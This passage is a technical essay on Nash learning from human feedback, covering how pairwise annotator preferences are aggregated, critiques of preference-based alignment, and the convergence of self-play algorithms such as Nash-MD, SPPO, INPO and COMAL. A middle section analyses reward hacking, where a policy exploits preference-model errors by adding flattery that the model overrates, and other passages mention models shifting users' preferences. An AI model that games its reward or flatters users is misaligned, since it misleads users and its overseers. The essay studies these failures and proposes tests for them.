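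The guarantee also weakens as the number of responses grows. Kim and colleagues show that, with *M* possible responses, no method based on pairwise comparisons can guarantee every response more than 2/*M* of its first-choice share in every population. This fraction is two thirds for three responses and 0.2 per cent for a thousand. Particular populations may allow much better results, and a developer can calculate the guarantee for a given set of preferences from the sum of the limits. Still, a developer who wants proportional shares would probably do better to ask annotators for their favourite among several answers, because this records first choices that pairwise comparisons don't capture.

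## The objection that pairwise preferences are the wrong thing to satisfy

Some critics object to relying on people's choices, however a rule combines them. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators prefer a confident but false answer to a correct one because they haven't checked the facts. The policy that maximises the fitted reward, the von Neumann winner and the Stackelberg leader all give the false answer every time, and Kim and colleagues' proportional rule gives it 60 per cent of the time. These rules use only the number of annotators who prefer each answer, so the results would be the same if the 60 had excellent reasons.

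### What a preference leaves out

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call approaches *preferentist* if they treat preferences as an adequate account of what people value and then try to satisfy them. They accept that preferences are evidence about people's values but deny that satisfying preferences should be the aim.

Critics argue that a preference carries little information. It ranks one option above another without showing why, and it may reflect a habit, a liking or a considered judgement. People construct preferences from reasons, and those reasons determine what they would choose in a new case. Suppose two annotators prefer the shorter of two medical answers, one because it is short and the other because the longer answer contains an error. Their choices are identical, but they would disagree about a long answer with no error. A preference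 model trained on such choices lacks the information needed to determine which reason will apply to the next pair.

Some choices also have no better option. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether to stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty or move to one that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may think neither option is better, yet not consider them equal. If they were equal, a small improvement to one would make it the better choice, and here it may not. If a hundred annotators can't rank two answers but have to pick one, and they choose at random, the result counts as a tie between equally good answers in the game. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a good assistant would recognise that such a choice is hard, help the person understand it, and leave the decision to them.

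Preferences also change. People adapt to what is available, and an assistant that optimises for what they want now may shift or manipulate what they want later. NLHF treats the preference probabilities as fixed, so the payoff doesn't measure whether an answer helps someone think or changes their taste.

Much of *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* criticises the use of a single utility or reward function and the proposal to maximise a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. NLHF avoids these criticisms because it needs no utility function and can represent cyclic preferences. The paper's other criticisms still apply, since a preference model learns from the same comparisons as a reward model.

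### What annotators judge, and what should replace preferences

Developers often ask annotators to judge how well a response follows instructions, or whether it is harmful, rather than to report what they want for themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call these *goodness-of-a-kind* judgements, because they concern how well something meets a particular standard. On this reading, developers who say they align models with preferences are already using annotators to teach the model a standard.

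The majority view depends on which question people are asked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Their answers may be good evidence of what users enjoy, but they leave out the writers' legal and moral claims, and a developer might reasonably give copyright holders a veto. Majorities can also misjudge harm. If most annotators don't notice antisemitic tropes, a model trained on their majority view will probably reproduce them.

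Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each system with the standards appropriate to its role. A general-purpose assistant would be uncertain about what its user wants, respect the user's values, and refuse to harm others on the user's behalf. The people affected by a system would negotiate its standards. If those people haven't reached an agreement, developers could use the standards those people would probably agree to. Where a system has little effect on outsiders, different groups could run different systems.

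Gabriel (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in *A Matter of Principle?*, using an argument he also developed in a paper with Geoff Keeling. He criticises two common aims for AI: following human intentions, and being helpful, honest and harmless. He argues that both are incomplete guidance for systems that deal with many parties in many domains, and that neither takes seriously the need to justify a system to the people it affects, who may disagree about value. He would instead align AI with principles that result from fair processes.

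Gabriel's demand for justification applies to the von Neumann winner, though his criticism isn't directed at it. Defenders can answer that the game is a fair process, since it counts every annotator equally and chooses a policy that no rival beats. This answer works best when the people voting know what they are deciding. An annotator paid to pick the better of two replies about a tax form hasn't knowingly helped decide how a model should advise everyone who asks about tax.

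### Whose comparisons count

A small group of people usually supplies the comparisons. Halpern and colleagues point out that a learned preference model has to generalise from this group to a broader population of users. The people affected may differ from both groups and include some who never use the language model.

A developer can correct for this by giving annotators different weights. If annotator *i* has weight $w_i$, the preference probability becomes

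$$P_w(y \succ z) \;=\; \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\mathbf{1}[\,i \text{ prefers } y \text{ to } z\,]}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the annotator prefers *y* and 0 otherwise. The following table shows what happens in the running example when one group counts twice.

| Group that counts twice | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 14% | 57% |
| 30 who rank A, B, C | 100% | 0% | 0% |
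| 30 who rank B, C, A | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| 25 who rank C, A, B | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 15 who rank A, C, B | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Doubling the weight of just 15 people makes A the Condorcet winner. Giving a group more weight can also raise the probability of its last choice. When the people who rank B first and A last count twice, B's probability rises from 14 to 40 per cent, but A's rises too, from 29 to 50.

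Each row of the table is a von Neumann winner for its own set of weights. The minimax theorem guarantees a winner for any weights, so it gives a developer no reason to prefer one set of weights over another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that judgements of harm could come from the people most directly exposed to it, partly because they tend to know more about its effects. They add that in cases of serious disagreement, one might even give all the weight to the person who objects most strongly. A developer could apply the first suggestion to NLHF by changing the weights, but the second requires knowing how strongly people object, which a choice between two answers doesn't show.

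### When a model supplies the verdicts

The theory defines the payoff by the choice of a randomly selected person, but training uses a model's prediction of that choice. Munos and colleagues suggest starting from a language model prompted to choose between two answers, then refining it on human comparisons. Even if people's preferences were the right target, the policy would be optimising an estimate of them, which may contain errors that people don't share, including the cycles found in AI judges.

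*Reward hacking* occurs when a system gets a high reward without doing what its designers intended. Munos and colleagues write that optimising preferences directly has "the potential to avoid reward hacking", though they don't claim to have shown that it does. The idea has some merit because a win rate can't exceed 1, which limits the gain from any trick, and the opponent in the game can exploit a trick that has a weakness.

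We can test how far this protection goes by adding a response D to the running example. D flatters the user without answering the question, and people prefer each of A, B and C to it by 80 to 20. We assume the preference model is accurate except that it overrates D in one of two ways.

| Predicted win rate of D | Von Neumann winner of the learned game | Response with the highest fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
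| 0.52 against A, B and C | D 100% | A |
| 0.95 against B and C, 0.20 against A | A 56%, C 38%, D 6% | D |

The last column assumes that a developer fits the reward to the same predictions and samples pairs evenly. In the second row, the game limits the effect of the trick because A still beats D, so a policy that often gives D would lose to A. The reward still favours D, whose two large wins give it the best average. In the first row, the game does worse than the reward. A predicted win rate of 52 per cent against every rival is enough to give D all the probability, while A keeps the highest average.

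Flattery, confidence and length probably resemble the first row more than the second, because a policy can add them to almost any answer. If the preference model rates a flattering version of A above plain A, the policy can add flattery to the answer that would have exposed D. Once both players in self-play flatter the user, neither gains an advantage, but a player who stops will lose. The developer can't detect this from the policy's win rate against its own copy, which is 50 per cent throughout.

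The damage depends on the preference model's largest errors. Let $\hat P$ be the learned preference model and $\hat p$ a von Neumann winner of the game it defines. If every predicted probability is within ε of the true one, then for any rival *q*,

$$P(q \succ \hat p) \;\le\; \hat P(q \succ \hat p) + \varepsilon \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon.$$

The first step holds because averaging over responses can't increase the largest error, and the second because no rival beats $\hat p$ in the learned game. So the policy's true exploitability is at most ε. In the first row of the table, the largest error is 0.32, and the policy's exploitability is zero under the preference model but 0.30 under people's actual preferences. This gap can occur even when the model has high average accuracy on ordinary comparisons, because training moves the policy toward answers that the model overrates, and those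 may be rare in the test data.

In an experiment by Tripathi and colleagues, another model rewrote losing answers, and the rewrites swayed AI judges far more often in direct comparisons than in separate ratings. This counts against the idea that pairwise judging is inherently harder to fool. But the experiment didn't train the rewriting model against the judges, so it doesn't show how often a policy would discover such tricks by itself or how heavily it would use them.

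A direct test would train one policy against a preference model and another against a reward model, using the same human data. At several points in training, people and the model each policy was trained against would compare that policy's answers with those of the reference policy. If a policy's win rate kept rising under the learned model but stalled or fell under human judgment, the policy would be exploiting the model's errors. Evaluation by a second language model would be weaker evidence, since it may share the learned model's weaknesses. Munos and colleagues evaluated their policies with Google's PaLM 2 Large language model, so a higher win rate in their experiments couldn't by itself show that a policy had avoided exploiting such errors.

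### Putting better judgements into the game

Defenders of NLHF can reply that the game fixes only how to combine judgements and leaves open where they come from. Annotators could check the facts before choosing, or they could judge which answer better follows an agreed principle. The minimax argument requires only that the payoffs for the two orders of a pair add up to one. So a developer could use

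$$J(y \succ z) \;=\; \sum_k v_k\,J_k(y \succ z),$$

where $J_k(y \succ z)$ is the probability that an informed judge finds *y* better than *z* on principle *k*, and the weights $v_k$ add up to one.

This would extend existing practice. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes specifying rules or principles as an essential part of training language models with human or AI feedback. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish the rule a system uses to combine judgements from the social objective that the rule serves, so they could accept the game as a procedure while rejecting the satisfaction of preferences as its purpose.

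*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* argues that the public can evaluate openly stated principles more easily than large datasets of individual choices. It builds on John Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose principles for a society without knowing what position they will hold in it, so they can't favour themselves. A developer could ask people to choose the weights in the game under the same condition.

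But principles don't remove the problem of aggregation. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* points out that it is often unclear whether an answer upholds a principle, or what to do when two principles conflict. Halpern and colleagues add that a model's written constitution is itself made by combining people's preferences about principles.

A patient asking about a serious diagnosis might get one of three answers. Answer A states the prognosis bluntly in figures, B explains it gently and at length, and C offers brief reassurance and refers the patient to a doctor. The ranking is A, B, C for honesty, B, C, A for kindness, and C, A, B for brevity. If the three principles have equal weight, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one, so the von Neumann winner gives each answer a third of the time. Few people would want chance to decide whether a patient gets an honest prognosis.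 If honesty is a requirement that C fails, the developer has to remove C before computing the equilibrium. A then beats B on honesty and brevity, so the policy always answers A, but this result depends more on the decision to require honesty than on the equilibrium.

On this reply, the equilibrium is therefore an incomplete alignment target, because it is good only relative to a payoff that someone has to justify on other grounds. Moving to better judgements also weakens the simplest argument for the von Neumann winner, which was that no rival gives answers people prefer more often than not. In the example of the false answer, suppose that all 100 annotators check the facts and then choose the correct answer. The new equilibrium always gives the correct answer, but a rival that gives the false one would still win 60 to 40 among people who haven't checked, so the developer has to defend the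 policy by saying that those 60 people are wrong.

Another difficulty arises when annotators judge answers by a shared standard, such as accuracy. If they disagree about which answer is more accurate, at least some of them are mistaken, and the sensible response is to find out who is right. Randomising between answers based on preference margins that reflect those mistakes serves no purpose. The game is more useful when informed people accept the same facts but weigh honesty, kindness and brevity differently.

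## What the training algorithms converge to

A developer can't find the von Neumann winner simply by training each new policy to beat the last one. In the running example, training would follow the cycle from A to C to B and back to A indefinitely.

*Fictitious play*, a method from 1951, instead trains each new policy against the average of all earlier ones. Suppose the first policy always answers A, and each later policy is the best reply to that average, keeping the previous policy's answer if there is a tie. The average then approaches the von Neumann winner.

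| Policies so far | A | B | C | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 23% | 21% | 56% | 0.014 |
| 121 | 26% | 17% | 57% | 0.006 |
| 219 | 26% | 16% | 57% | 0.004 |
| Limit | 29% | 14% | 57% | 0 |

The individual policies never converge. Between the second and third rows, fictitious play produces 27 policies that always answer A, then 56 that always answer C, then 15 that always answer B, and the runs keep getting longer. Fictitious play has *average-iterate* convergence, meaning the average of its policies approaches the target. In *last-iterate* convergence, the latest policy itself approaches the target.

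Developers normally release the latest policy. To release the average of 219 language models, they would have to store all of them and pick one at random for each prompt. At two bytes per parameter, 219 copies of a model with 8 billion parameters take up about 3.5 terabytes. Munos and colleagues point out that training against such an average also takes a lot of resources, because the opponent's responses have to come from many stored models.

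### Why self-play circles while its average converges

Self-play usually takes smaller steps than a full best reply. The ordinary self-play update given earlier, known as multiplicative weights or Hedge, can be written with margins as

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;=\; \frac{\pi_t(y)\,e^{\,\eta\, m_t(y)}}{Z_t}, \qquad m_t(y) = P(y \succ \pi_t) - \tfrac12,$$

where η is the step size and $Z_t$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Responses that beat the current policy gain probability. It is a *no-regret* method: over many rounds, and with suitable step sizes, no fixed response would have done noticeably better on average against the same opponents.

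A short calculation shows what happens to the latest policy in a cycle. Suppose the von Neumann winner $p^*$ uses every response, as in the running example. Every response then ties with $p^*$, so $p^*$ ties with $\pi_t$, and the update gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^*\|\pi_{t+1}) \;=\; \mathrm{KL}(p^*\|\pi_t) + \log Z_t.$$

The policy ties with itself, so the average of $m_t(y)$ under $\pi_t$ is zero. An average of exponentials is at least the exponential of the average, so $\log Z_t$ is never negative, and it is positive unless all responses do equally well against $\pi_t$. Each step therefore takes the policy further from the equilibrium. If the running example starts with probability one third on each response and uses a step size of 1, the first step raises the divergence from 0.1429 to 0.1436, and later steps spiral outward.

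The same update keeps the average under control. No probability can exceed one, so no response can have gained too much over *T* rounds. Taking logarithms and adding up the updates gives, for every response *y*,

$$P(y \succ \bar\pi_T) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \frac{\log\big(1/\pi_1(y)\big)}{\eta T} + \frac{\eta}{8},$$

where $\bar\pi_T$ is the average of the first *T* policies. With the best choice of η, the right side is $\sqrt{\log(1/\pi_1(y))/(2T)}$. For three responses that start with equal probability, about 5,500 rounds guarantee an exploitability below 0.01.

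The logarithm is small for three responses but can be large for a language model. A response of a few hundred words may have a starting probability near $e^{-200}$, and the bound then requires a million rounds. Training may need far fewer rounds than this worst-case guarantee, but the bound suggests that the main difficulty is with responses the first policy rarely gives.

The outward spiral comes from cycles in the preferences. If there is a Condorcet winner, $p^*$ beats every other policy, and its advantage over $\pi_t$ is subtracted from the right side of the divergence equation. With small enough steps, the subtracted term outweighs $\log Z_t$, and the latest policy approaches the Condorcet winner. How much the choice of algorithm matters therefore depends partly on how common cycles are among good answers.

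### The regularised game

Adding a KL penalty for both players makes the problem easier. The payoff becomes

$$J_\beta(p,q) \;=\; P(p \succ q) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Munos and colleagues (who write τ for the penalty weight β) prove that the KL penalty gives this game exactly one equilibrium. Without the penalty, a player's payoff is linear in their own policy, so several policies can tie for the best reply to an opponent. The penalty makes the payoff strictly concave, which leaves only one best reply.

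But this equilibrium is a different policy from the von Neumann winner, so an algorithm can converge to it exactly and still produce a policy that loses to a rival not subject to the penalty. In the running example, with a reference policy of one third each, the best such rival wins 54.8 per cent of comparisons against the equilibrium policy at β = 1, 52.3 per cent at β = 0.1 and 50.4 per cent at β = 0.01.

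The penalty also stops the spiral. Each step still pushes the policy outward by an amount that grows with the square of the step size, while the pull toward the equilibrium grows with the step size itself, so the pull wins when steps are small. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2026), in *COMAL*, give a precise version for *mirror descent*, which here means multiplicative weights applied to the regularised game:

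$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\beta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta\beta}\,e^{\,\eta P(y \succ \pi_t)}.$$

If the step size η is at most $\beta/(\beta^2 + 0.5)$, where β is the regularisation strength, each step reduces the remaining divergence from the regularised equilibrium by at least a fraction ηβ/2. At β = 0.1 and the largest permitted step size, this is about 1 per cent, so about 470 steps are enough to reduce the divergence a hundredfold. This result shows that pure self-play has last-iterate convergence in the regularised game when updates are exact and steps are small enough, which Munos and colleagues had not expected.

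### Nash-MD, step by step

Munos and colleagues' own algorithm, Nash-MD, changes the opponent. Each round has two steps.

1. Mix the current policy with the reference policy by multiplying powers of their probabilities, which gives a *geometric mixture*:
$$\tilde\pi_t(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta_t\beta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta_t\beta}.$$
2. Improve on this mixture by playing against it:
$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \tilde\pi_t(y)\,e^{\,\eta_t P(y \succ \tilde\pi_t)}.$$

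Mirror descent starts from the same mixture but measures win rates against the current policy $\pi_t$. With $\tilde\pi_t$ as the opponent as well, Munos and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\|\pi_{t+1}) \;\le\; (1-\eta_t\beta)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\|\pi_t) + 2\eta_t^2,$$

where $\pi^*_\beta$ is the regularised equilibrium. The first term is the pull and the second is the outward push. A constant step size would allow a remaining divergence of up to 2η/β, so they shrink the steps over time. With $\eta_t = 2/(\beta(t+2))$,

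$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\|\pi_T) \;\le\; \frac{8}{\beta^2\,(T+1)}.$$

The guarantee applies to the last policy, and the algorithm needs to keep only the current policy and the reference policy.

In the running example at β = 0.1, the first round gives the reward solution calculated earlier, with A at 51 per cent, B at 22 and C at 26. After four rounds the shares are 49, 20 and 31 per cent, and they eventually converge to the equilibrium of 44, 21 and 35. The bound is loose and guarantees a divergence of at most 0.01 only after about 80,000 rounds.

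A language model can't carry out these updates exactly because it has too many possible responses. Munos and colleagues therefore use a policy-gradient version, Nash-MD-PG. For each prompt, it draws *y* from the current policy and *y′* from the mixture, then changes the parameters θ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\left(P(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac12 - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right).$$

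The response becomes more likely if its winning margin exceeds its penalty. This version differs from the theorem's by taking one gradient step per round instead of solving each round exactly, and by treating the reference policy's share of the mixture as a separate setting. If that share is zero, the opponent is the current policy, which is ordinary self-play. If the mixture is entirely the reference policy, training finds a best reply to that fixed opponent, and a third policy may well beat that reply.

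It also mixes the two models one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, which can give a different result from mixing whole responses. Suppose both models start a response with "Yes" or "No" equally often. After "No" they agree on how to continue. After "Yes" there are two possible continuations, to which one model gives probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent and the other 10 and 90. An equal geometric mixture of whole responses starts with "Yes" only 37.5 per cent of the time, because it gives less weight to openings after which the models disagree. A token-by-token mixture starts with "Yes" half the time. Munos and colleagues leave the effect of this difference to future work.

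Munos and colleagues also propose Nash-EMA, a method related to fictitious play that needs fewer computing resources. The policy trains against a single network whose parameters are a moving average of the policy's past parameters, with recent ones counting more. Averaging the parameters of several networks doesn't produce the average of their policies, although Munos and colleagues cite earlier work in which it was a reasonable approximation. They give no convergence theorem for Nash-EMA.

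### From an update to a training loss

Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), the method from Swamy and colleagues described above, aims to solve the game without a penalty. It can use any no-regret learning method to find the von Neumann winner, including in tasks that take many actions. For a single response to a prompt, it reduces to the multiplicative-weights update, so its guarantee covers the average policy. Swamy and colleagues approximated the update with general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithms and tested this version on robotic and game tasks.

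Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, wanted something easier to run on a large language model. Their method, SPPO, takes the logarithm of the same update and turns it into a regression problem. With win rates in place of margins, the normalising term becomes $e^{\eta/2}Z_t$, and the exact next policy satisfies

$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y)}{\pi_t(y)} \;=\; \eta\,P(y \succ \pi_t) - \log\big(e^{\eta/2} Z_t\big).$$

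In each round, SPPO samples *K* responses per prompt from the current policy, has a preference model compare them, and averages the results to estimate each response's win rate $\hat P(y \succ \pi_t)$. It then trains the next policy to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_t}\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - \eta\Big(\hat P(y \succ \pi_t) - \tfrac12\Big)\right)^2.$$

The loss replaces the normalising term with η/2, which amounts to setting $\log Z_t$ to zero. The error is at most η²/8, which is harmless for small steps, but with large steps the target probabilities may not add up to 100 per cent. In the running example, starting from probabilities of one third each, a step size of 10 gives targets that add up to 107 per cent.

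Wu and colleagues prove that the average of SPPO's policies approaches the von Neumann winner at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ if the network can represent every exact update. The theorem doesn't cover the last policy, which is the one a developer would release.

Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO), by Zhang and colleagues, follows mirror descent in the regularised game and avoids estimating win rates. For two responses, the normalising term cancels, and the exact next policy satisfies

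$$h(\pi; y, y') \;=\; \eta\big[P(y \succ \pi_t) - P(y' \succ \pi_t)\big],$$

where

$$h(\pi; y, y') = \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(y')} - (1-\eta\beta)\log\frac{\pi_t(y)}{\pi_t(y')} - \eta\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')}.$$

The right side of the first equation still contains two win rates. But suppose we draw both responses at random from $\pi_t$, call the preferred one $y^+$ and the other $y^-$, and minimise

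$$\mathbb{E}\Big(h(\pi; y^+, y^-) - \frac{\eta}{2}\Big)^2.$$

Expanding the square shows that every term involving π is the same as it would be with the true difference in win rates, so the best policy is the same. One comparison per pair is therefore enough. With exact updates and small steps, the last policy approaches the regularised equilibrium.

### Reaching the equilibrium without the penalty's shift

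COMAL, the method that gives its paper its name, removes the penalty's shift by repeatedly moving the reference policy. It solves the regularised game, makes the solution the new reference policy, and solves the game again. The penalty then limits only how far each round can move. The result of a round satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^*\|\pi_{t+1}) \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(p^*\|\pi_t) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1}\|\pi_t).$$

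Plain self-play has the opposite effect. Multiplicative weights adjusts the policy to its current opponent, and the divergence grows by $\log Z_t$, whereas a round of COMAL ends with a policy suited to playing against itself, and the divergence shrinks by the length of the step. The first rounds of the running example with β = 0.1 give the following results.

| Round | A | B | C | Divergence from the von Neumann winner | Exploitability |
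|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.143 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 44.1% | 20.6% | 35.4% | 0.098 | 0.023 |
| 2 | 47.1% | 12.3% | 40.6% | 0.074 | 0.011 |
| 3 | 44.5% | 8.2% | 47.3% | 0.060 | 0.014 |

The policy spirals inward, and its divergence falls every round. But exploitability rises slightly in the third round because B has temporarily become too rare, so a developer who measured only exploitability might wrongly conclude that training had started to fail.

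Liu and colleagues prove that COMAL's last policy converges to a von Neumann winner, even if each round's game is solved only approximately, as long as each round makes enough progress. They also tested several methods on a three-response cycle with win rates of 90, 90 and 80 per cent. SPPO circled away from the equilibrium, as did repeated versions of direct preference optimisation (DPO) and identity preference optimisation (IPO), two methods that train directly on comparisons. INPO settled at a point with a constant gap, as the theory of the regularised game predicts. Only COMAL reached the equilibrium.

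Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, avoid the penalty and COMAL's inner training loop altogether. They analyse *optimistic multiplicative weights*, an existing algorithm that looks one step ahead. Write θ for the list of log-probabilities of all responses, up to a constant, and *M* for the table of margins. Each round takes a provisional step against the previous round's provisional policy, then goes back and takes the real step against the new one:

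$$\theta_{t+1/2} = \theta_t + \eta M \pi_{t-1/2}, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta M \pi_{t+1/2}.$$

The provisional policy is an easily computed guess at where the real step will end, so the method uses two simple updates to approximate a round of COMAL. Chen and colleagues prove that, after an initial phase, the last policy approaches a von Neumann winner exponentially fast.

The speed of convergence depends on ε, the smallest probability in the equilibrium that the method approaches. Their rate is proportional to ε³, so dividing ε by ten divides the rate by a thousand. With a thousand responses, ε is at most 0.001. They believe these bounds are looser than necessary, and their simulations, with up to 100 responses, support the approach. They lacked the resources to test it on a language model.

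Both theorems assume that some von Neumann winner gives positive probability to every response the initial policy can give. The running example satisfies this condition, but a language model almost certainly doesn't. If a von Neumann winner gives positive probability to every response, then each response wins exactly half its comparisons against that winner. A language model gives some probability to every string of text, so meaningless strings would have to tie with the von Neumann winner. The condition also fails whenever there is a Condorcet winner, as in the colour example.

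For COMAL, this seems to be a limit of the proof more than of the method. The divergence inequality above holds for any von Neumann winner within reach of the initial policy. If the von Neumann winner always gives response *w*, each round changes the probability of *w* by

$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(w)}{\pi_t(w)} \;=\; \frac{P(w \succ \pi_{t+1}) - \tfrac12}{\beta} + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1}\|\pi_t).$$

If *w* is a Condorcet winner, the right side is positive until the policy always gives *w*. So with exact solutions, COMAL finds Condorcet winners even though the theorem excludes them.

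### Answers that the policy never tries

All these results assume that the algorithm knows or can estimate how well every response would do against the others. In practice it learns only about the responses it samples. Suppose the reference policy in the running example produces C once in a million responses. Self-play compares A with B, learns that A wins, and moves toward A. It almost never samples C, so it is unlikely to learn that C beats A.

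With a strong penalty this hardly matters, because the regularised equilibrium stays close to the reference policy. When the policy almost always answers A, the game multiplies C's probability relative to A's by about $e^{0.05/\beta}$. At β = 0.01 the factor is about 148, and C remains very rare. At β = 0.002 it is about 70 billion, so the equilibrium policy must answer C often, but the algorithm still has to find that policy.

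Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, prove that INPO can fail in this way. They construct a game in which, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy in the first *T* rounds stays a fixed distance from the regularised equilibrium if

$$4n(T+1) \;\le\; \delta\, e^{1/(4\beta)},$$

where *n* is the number of samples per round. For β = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the failure lasts for about 900 million samples. For β = 0.1, the condition never holds, so the result rules nothing out. The game is a worst case, and it doesn't show that real training runs miss important answers. But it does show that sampling from a changing policy is not enough to guarantee exploration.

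Their remedy, Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO), draws one response in each pair from an earlier policy and the other from an *explorer*, a policy chosen to reveal parts of the game that the data covers poorly. It also adds a term that stabilises the updates. Nan and colleagues prove a bound on ENPO's *regret*, the total shortfall over all rounds of training, that has no exponential dependence on 1/β. For language models they use a practical substitute for the explorer, because the exact one is hard to find.

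A developer can also leave part of the work until a prompt arrives. Koriyama and Liang's Markov chain would do this, but it can only approximate the regularised equilibrium. A more direct method would be to draw several responses, have a preference model compare every pair, and solve the small game among them. If a policy gives A, B and C equally often, eight draws include all three 88 per cent of the time. The resulting answers are A 29 per cent of the time, B 17 per cent and C 54 per cent, with an exploitability of 0.006. This method takes up to 28 comparisons per prompt and can't recover an answer that isn't drawn.

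### What each method can claim

The table summarises the guarantees for exact updates.

| Method | Opponent during training | Target | What converges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | Mixture of current and reference policies | Regularised equilibrium | Last policy |
| Nash-EMA | Network with averaged parameters | Regularised equilibrium | No theorem |
| SPO | Current policy | Von Neumann winner | Average policy |
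| SPPO | Current policy | Von Neumann winner | Average policy |
| INPO | Current policy | Regularised equilibrium | Last policy |
| COMAL | Current policy, with a moving reference policy | Von Neumann winner | Last policy, if an equilibrium uses every response |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | Provisional next policy | Von Neumann winner | Last policy, under the same condition |
| ENPO | Earlier policies and an explorer | Regularised equilibrium | Bound on regret over all rounds |

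Published comparisons don't always agree with these entries. A table in *COMAL* marks Nash-MD as not converging, although the paper's text describes it as converging in the regularised game. Chen and colleagues describe Nash-MD's convergence as exponentially fast, but the theorem by Munos and colleagues gives the slower rate of 1/*T*.

A developer who releases the last policy from Nash-MD or INPO can claim to approximate the regularised equilibrium, and should report β and the reference policy, since both affect the target. A developer who releases the last policy from SPO or SPPO cannot make such a claim when preferences form a cycle. COMAL and optimistic multiplicative weights have the strongest case for approximating the von Neumann winner itself, but only in games small enough for their conditions to make sense. Convergence does not settle whether any of these runs has a fixed objective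 while its opponent keeps changing.

### From exact updates to a training run

The proofs treat a policy as a list of probabilities that can take any values. Any mixture of two such lists is another such list, and the minimax theorem relies on this. A neural network of fixed size may be unable to represent the mixture of two policies that it can represent separately. In an extreme case, a network that could only represent always answering A, always answering B or always answering C would have no unbeaten policy in the running example. Large language models are far more flexible, but an update that improves the answer to one prompt also changes the answers to others, which the theorems don't allow for.

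Estimates of win rates are noisy. Against an even mixture of A, B and C, A's true margin is 0.05. If SPPO estimates it from five sampled opponents and a preference model that gives exact probabilities, the standard error is 0.048. If the preference model returns only a winner for each pair, the standard error is 0.22, and the sign of a single update is nearly random. Averaging over many prompts helps to the extent that the same habit, such as excessive length, appears across them.

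In their language-model experiments, Liu and colleagues drew five responses per prompt and kept the best and worst, according to the preference model, as the training pair. This gives a clearer signal than a random pair. But INPO's loss gives the right update only when both responses are random draws from the current policy, so selecting the extremes changes its target policy.

Training runs are short compared with what the theorems require. Liu and colleagues report that the original INPO experiments ran for three rounds. They ran 18 themselves and updated COMAL's reference policy every six, so COMAL solved three regularised games, each only roughly. After three rounds of self-play with five or more equally likely responses, the bound on the average policy's exploitability is above one half, which no policy's exploitability can exceed. Munos and colleagues trained for 10,000 gradient steps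 with β = 0.008. Even if each step counted as a full round of Nash-MD, their theorem would guarantee only that the divergence from the equilibrium is below 12.5, and a policy that far away could behave completely differently. Good results from such runs may be evidence that the updates are useful, but not that training has converged.

The equilibrium's guarantee also depends on how outputs are chosen after training. Some applications make a model more predictable by always choosing its most likely output. In the running example, the von Neumann winner would then produce C every time, and a rival that always answers B would win 60 per cent of comparisons. To keep the guarantee, a developer has to sample from the model at its trained probabilities.

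Since the theorems don't guarantee the result of a particular run, a developer would have to test the finished policy, for example by freezing it and training a rival solely to beat it. If the rival wins 55 per cent of comparisons, the policy's exploitability is at least 0.05. If the rival doesn't win more than half, the policy may still be exploitable, because a stronger rival or one that samples more unusual answers might have succeeded.

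## Whether the equilibrium is a coherent aim

In self-play, a policy trains against an opponent that changes every round, and the preferences it trains on may be cyclic. Someone could reasonably doubt that this process aims at anything. That doubt combines three separate questions: whether training has the same objective in every round, whether the finished policy maximises anything, and whether a group whose majority preferences form a cycle can have an aim.

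### An objective that stays fixed while the opponent moves

Munos and colleagues analyse self-play by defining the loss in round *t* as the negative of the policy's payoff against that round's opponent, $\ell_t(\pi) = -P_\beta(\pi \succ \pi_t)$. The same policy's loss can therefore change between rounds. Always answering A, for example, gives a low loss when the opponent mostly answers B and a high loss when it mostly answers C. The policy's win rate against a copy of itself does not measure progress either, because it is one half in every round.

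No fixed score for policies could replace these changing losses, because policies can beat one another in a cycle, and no score can rise at every step of a cycle. Even small self-play updates follow the gradient of a fixed function only if scores for individual responses fully explain the preference margins. In that case, the function is the policy's average score.

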